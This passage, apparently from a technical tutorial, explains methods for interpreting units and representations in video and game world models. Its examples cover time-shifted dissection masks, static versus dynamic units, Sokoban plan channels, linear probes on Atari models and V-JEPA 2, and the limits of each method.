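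| Concept mask | Pixels in the mask | IoU, unit A | IoU, unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ball" | 40,000 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| "Ball moving right" | 20,000 | 1 | 0.34 |
| "Ball moving left" | 20,000 | 0 | 0.34 |

If "ball" is the only concept on the list, both units get that label and nearly the same score. A more selective unit may get no label. If a unit responds only to fast balls moving up and to the right, and such balls appear in 3% of frames, its IoU with "ball" is 1,200/40,000 = 0.03 even if it marks those balls perfectly.

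### Masks from earlier and later frames

The two direction masks in the table need only one extra fact, the ball's position in the previous frame. A researcher who records whole episodes can build masks for other such concepts too:

- For an impending collision, mark the ball's pixels if it hits the paddle within the next five frames. It is worth also trying a mask at the point of impact, since a unit could represent the collision in either place.
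- For a hidden ghost, draw the ghost without the wall in front of it and mark its pixels.
- For a future position, use the ball's mask from a later frame.

The last idea works for any time shift τ, positive or negative:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_t |M_k(x_t) \cap L_c(x_{t+\tau})|}{\sum_t |M_k(x_t) \cup L_c(x_{t+\tau})|}$$

A unit that scores highest at τ = 5 is active where the ball will be five frames later. Small shifts are hard to interpret because the ball's masks in nearby frames overlap. If a ball six pixels wide moves two pixels sideways per frame, a unit that perfectly marks its present position still scores 4/8 = 0.5 for its position in the next frame. The masks no longer overlap after three frames.

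Simulators also allow a more direct test, in which a researcher renders the same final frame after two different histories, such as the ball arriving from the left or from the right. Any difference in a unit's output must then come from the earlier frames. As with masks for motion, the model has to process actual sequences of frames.

### Static and dynamic units in video networks

Researchers can also test whether a unit depends on motion without drawing any masks. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, did this for networks that name the action in a video or outline its moving objects. They call information static if a single frame provides it, as with colour and texture, and dynamic if it takes several frames. For the action networks, they compared each unit's responses to two kinds of video pair:

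- In a static pair, both videos have the same frames in different orders, so the appearance stays the same and the motion is scrambled.
- In a dynamic pair, both videos show the same movement in different artistic styles, so the colours and textures change.

Averaging a unit's activations gives one number per video. Over many pairs, with $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the two videos, the unit's score is the correlation

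$$s = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_1, z_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(z_2)}}$$

A unit is static if this value exceeds 0.5 only for static pairs, dynamic if only for dynamic pairs, joint if for both, and residual if for neither.

Most of the networks had mainly static and joint units, including networks whose filters span several frames. The clearest exceptions were "fast" networks, which process more frames at closer intervals. The training data also affected which types of unit developed. A "slow" network trained on Kinetics-400, a general collection of action videos, had only static and joint units in its last layer. The same architecture also developed dynamic and residual units when trained on Something-Something-v2, whose classes include moving something from left to right and moving something from right to left.

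Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, an extended version of the study, also give a static and a dynamic share for each layer. The share for each kind of pair is

$$\frac{e^{S}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}} + e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}} + e^{1}}$$

where *S* is the layer's average correlation for that kind of pair, and the 1 is the correlation for two identical videos. Working backwards from the published shares gives the correlations in the last two columns.

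| Network and training data | Static share | Dynamic share | Static correlation | Dynamic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, Kinetics-400 | 38.4% | 21.4% | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Slow, Something-Something-v2 | 32.6% | 23.6% | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Fast, Kinetics-400 | 30.9% | 27.3% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Fast, Something-Something-v2 | 23.0% | 28.5% | 0.25 | 0.47 |

These shares are not percentages of units. For example, the slow network trained on Kinetics-400 has a dynamic share of 21.4% but no units individually counted as dynamic. The static correlation is lower for both networks trained on Something-Something-v2, so their responses changed more when the same frames were reordered. The dynamic correlation is almost the same in the slow network and lower in the fast one, so there is no sign that this training made the layers less sensitive to appearance.

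Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that shape is a problem for this method. A horse keeps its shape after a change of style, so a unit that responds to its outline could count as dynamic without using motion. This may help explain why C2D, a network that filters each frame separately, had about as large a dynamic share as most of the networks with filters over time. The dynamic category is also very broad, since it would include both a unit for leftward motion and a unit for flashing lights.

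A game would allow cleaner pairs of clips. A researcher could change the colour palette without changing any shapes, then play the clip backwards instead of shuffling it. Unit A would respond to a ball moving right but not to the reversed clip. A world model may well have more dynamic units than these networks, because predicting the next frame depends more on motion than naming an action does, but nobody seems to have measured this.

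### Planned moves in a Sokoban network

Single units can also represent something that isn't in the picture yet. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. Like the CoinRun agent, the network learned from reward and is not a world model. But its recurrent layers are convolutional, so each channel of its hidden state is an activation map with one value per square of the board.

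Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand. Twenty represent the future path of a box and ten the future path of the player, with separate channels for up, down, left and right. If a "box right" channel is highly active on a square, the player will push a box right from that square at a later step. Another 29 channels combine several directions, and eight represent the immediate next move. Only eight mainly mark visible things, usually targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

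Ordinary dissection would mislabel a path channel. Suppose the board has four boxes and the network plans to push one of them right four times. The "box right" channel is active on the box's square and the next three. If the threshold is low enough to include all four squares, the channel and the "box" mask share one square of the seven they cover together, for an IoU of 0.14. The channel would pass the cutoff with the label "box", although three of its four active squares are empty. A mask of the squares from which a box will later be pushed right would match the channel exactly.

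Taufeeque and colleagues tested their labels in a similar way, using linear regression to predict each channel's activations from what is on the board and the moves the network later made. For the box channels, the predicted and actual activations had a correlation of 66.4%. With only the visible features, the correlation was below 20% for every channel. This is strange for the channels that mark targets, which are plainly visible, so the figure may understate what the current board explains, though the gap for the box channels is still large.

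They also found that many channels were shifted by a square or two relative to the board. The network still works as long as later layers allow for the shift, but a shift of one square reduces the overlap with a one-square object to zero. Before scoring units in a recurrent convolutional network, a researcher should therefore try several offsets and check the best one on other episodes, because trying 25 offsets makes a good match by chance more likely.

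The study's automatic labelling method resembles dissection with future masks. It tests how well each channel predicts moves in each direction, over several offsets and time ranges, and assigns a label if the AUC exceeds 0.95. Similar channels also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points. For box and player channels, the automatic labels had an F1 score of 73.7% against the manual labels (F1 combines the share of automatic labels that are right with the share of manual labels found).

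The network also uses these channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues deleted what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. This is strong evidence that a single channel can have a clear meaning that matches no visible object, at least in a small network whose layout mirrors the board.

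However, these channels are in the recurrent layers, so someone who dissected only the encoder would have missed the plan. The encoder has no activation function, so Taufeeque and colleagues don't treat its individual channels as meaningful and instead combine its weights with those of the next layer.

### Linear probes on two Atari world models

The Sokoban plan was easy to find because single channels carried it. A model could instead spread the same information over many units, like the road bend in the earlier driving example. A linear probe looks for such a code by fitting a weighted sum of the units' outputs $h_i$ to a known quantity *y*, such as the ball's position:

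$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i w_i h_i, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

The researcher fits the weights on some frames and calculates *R*² on others. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average $\bar{y}$, and a negative score is worse than that.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into a 4×4 grid of tokens, each chosen from a learned list of 512, and a transformer predicts the next tokens. DIAMOND produces the next frame by removing noise from an image. Its network narrows to a bottleneck and widens again, with "skip" connections that bypass the bottleneck. Zhang used 10,000 frames per game and read the true positions from the game's memory. The table gives the *R*² in Breakout for each model's best layer.

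| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

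Raw pixels do just as well as the models on the paddle and score, so those strong results aren't evidence that training created a useful representation of either. The ball results are more interesting because the controls fail, but the comparison with pixels may still favour the models too much. A 64×64 colour frame has 12,288 values, more than the 8,000 frames available to fit each probe, so the pixel probe may have failed partly because it overfit. In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes reached 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

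Zhang probed IRIS's encoder, before the transformer, for the ball's horizontal position and got an *R*² of 0.83. The best transformer layer added only 0.02, so the position was already easy to read from the encoder. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly models change over time, but these probes can't test that idea because they read position from single frames, not velocity.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the information is spread over many units. A single unit with a 4×4 activation map might be active only in the cell containing the ball. A probe that can weight each cell separately could then read the ball's column from that unit alone. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere across the screen, knowing which of the four columns it is in gives an *R*² of 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94. One good ball detector could therefore exceed the published score. Dissecting the convolutional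 units of IRIS's encoder would help show whether it has such a detector.

Zhang also tried to show that IRIS uses this information, by moving the activations in one layer along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the vector of probe weights scaled to length 1. The predicted tokens changed more as the shift α grew, with correlations of 0.97 for both ball coordinates and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. The correlations are weak evidence for this, because pushing activations further from their normal values in any direction will usually change the output more, and the study reports no comparison with random directions. It also measures only how much the prediction changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. At the largest shift reported, the ball directions changed the prediction about one sixteenth as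 much as the paddle direction did.

### Direction of motion in V-JEPA 2

Video transformers provide evidence of a code that really is spread across units. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting representations of missing parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2, which reconstructs missing pixels. They made 392 short clips of a single ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds, then trained linear probes on every layer. The probes could decode speed from the earliest layers, but they could decode direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. At that same depth, probes began to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones.

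Individual units at this depth do have preferred directions. Joseph and colleagues modelled each unit's output as

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\cos}\cos\theta + \beta_{\sin}\sin\theta$$

where θ is the direction of motion, and found preferred directions all around the circle. A unit that follows *y* = 5 + 5 cos θ, for example, peaks at 10 for a ball moving right. A mask for "ball moving right" would fit its strongest activations. But the unit still outputs 8.5 for motion at 45 degrees, and an output of 7.5 could mean 60 degrees above or below the horizontal. A second unit that prefers upward motion would resolve the ambiguity. So each unit can deserve a label even though the network needs several of them together to represent the direction.

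The full code for direction appears to span many more than two units. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for direction, removed the information it used, trained another on the remainder, and continued until the probes failed, which took about 40 to 50 rounds at this depth. They then tried to make the activations indicate a different direction. Changing them along one probe's weights left an average error of over 80 degrees, barely better than the 90 degrees expected from no change. Changing them along all the probes' weights reduced the error to below 0.5 degrees.

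These results show that the direction of motion is stored many times over, so no single edit removes or replaces it. They are weaker evidence of how the model uses that information, because the reported error concerns the direction decoded from the activations, not a predicted video. One would expect probes to give the desired answer once every activation-space direction they rely on has been changed. The number of rounds may also depend on the clips, which all show one ball on a plain floor.

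In a different experiment, Joseph and colleagues stopped the layers about a third of the way through the network from attending to patches that were close in both space and time. The probe's *R*² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy at recognising impossible videos fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at classifying still photographs hardly changed (33.7% to 33.1%). However, the probes for direction and for possible videos relied on combinations of units that overlapped no more than random ones would. Both abilities seem to depend on the same local comparisons between frames, but there is no sign that the network reuses a shared "direction" variable to judge physics.

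### When a probe finds information the model ignores

The Atari and video results both depend on probes, and a probe can succeed by relying on activations that the network itself doesn't use. Suppose ten units all output the ball's position, but the next layer uses only one of them. A standard linear probe weights all ten equally and predicts the position perfectly, even though nine tenths of its weight is on units that the next layer doesn't use. If a researcher then shifts the activations by 1 along the probe's direction, each unit changes by 1/√10, or about 0.32. The unit that the next layer uses therefore changes less than a third as much as it would if the researcher shifted it alone by 1.

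Something like this seems to have happened in Sokoban. Earlier work had found the network's plans with linear probes, and Taufeeque and colleagues compared edits along those probes with edits to the channels they had labelled. They measured the share of attempts that made the player take the intended different action.

| What the edit changed | Labelled channels | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Planned box moves | 86.3% | 82.5% |
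| Planned player moves | 53.2% | 20.7% |

They conclude that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The difference is large for the player's moves but within the stated margins of error for the boxes, so a probe can come close to what the network uses.

Labels have the same weakness in principle, since a unit can match a mask perfectly and still have no effect on later layers. Researchers can ablate a labelled unit on its own, though, whereas a probe's direction usually spans many units. But a probe can find a quantity that no single unit represents, and it can predict continuous values such as speed without a mask.

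The two methods also fail differently. If no unit gets the label "ball", the position may be spread over several units, or the masks may be offset or too small for the threshold. A linear probe can still find the position in these cases, but it can miss information that needs a more complicated readout. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, Zhang's linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position and a small neural network scored 0.91. But a more powerful probe isn't always better evidence, because the ball is visible in the frame and a powerful enough probe could find it from the raw pixels. Its success on a layer may show only that the layer still contains the information.

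A researcher can connect the two methods by fitting the same probe to one unit's activation map, then to the maps of the best five units, then to the whole layer. If the *R*² for the ball's position is 0.80 with one unit and 0.83 with the whole layer, a label on that unit fairly describes where the information is. If the *R*² is 0.10 with one unit and rises steadily as more are added, the information is spread across units, and labels on individual units will poorly describe how the layer represents the ball.
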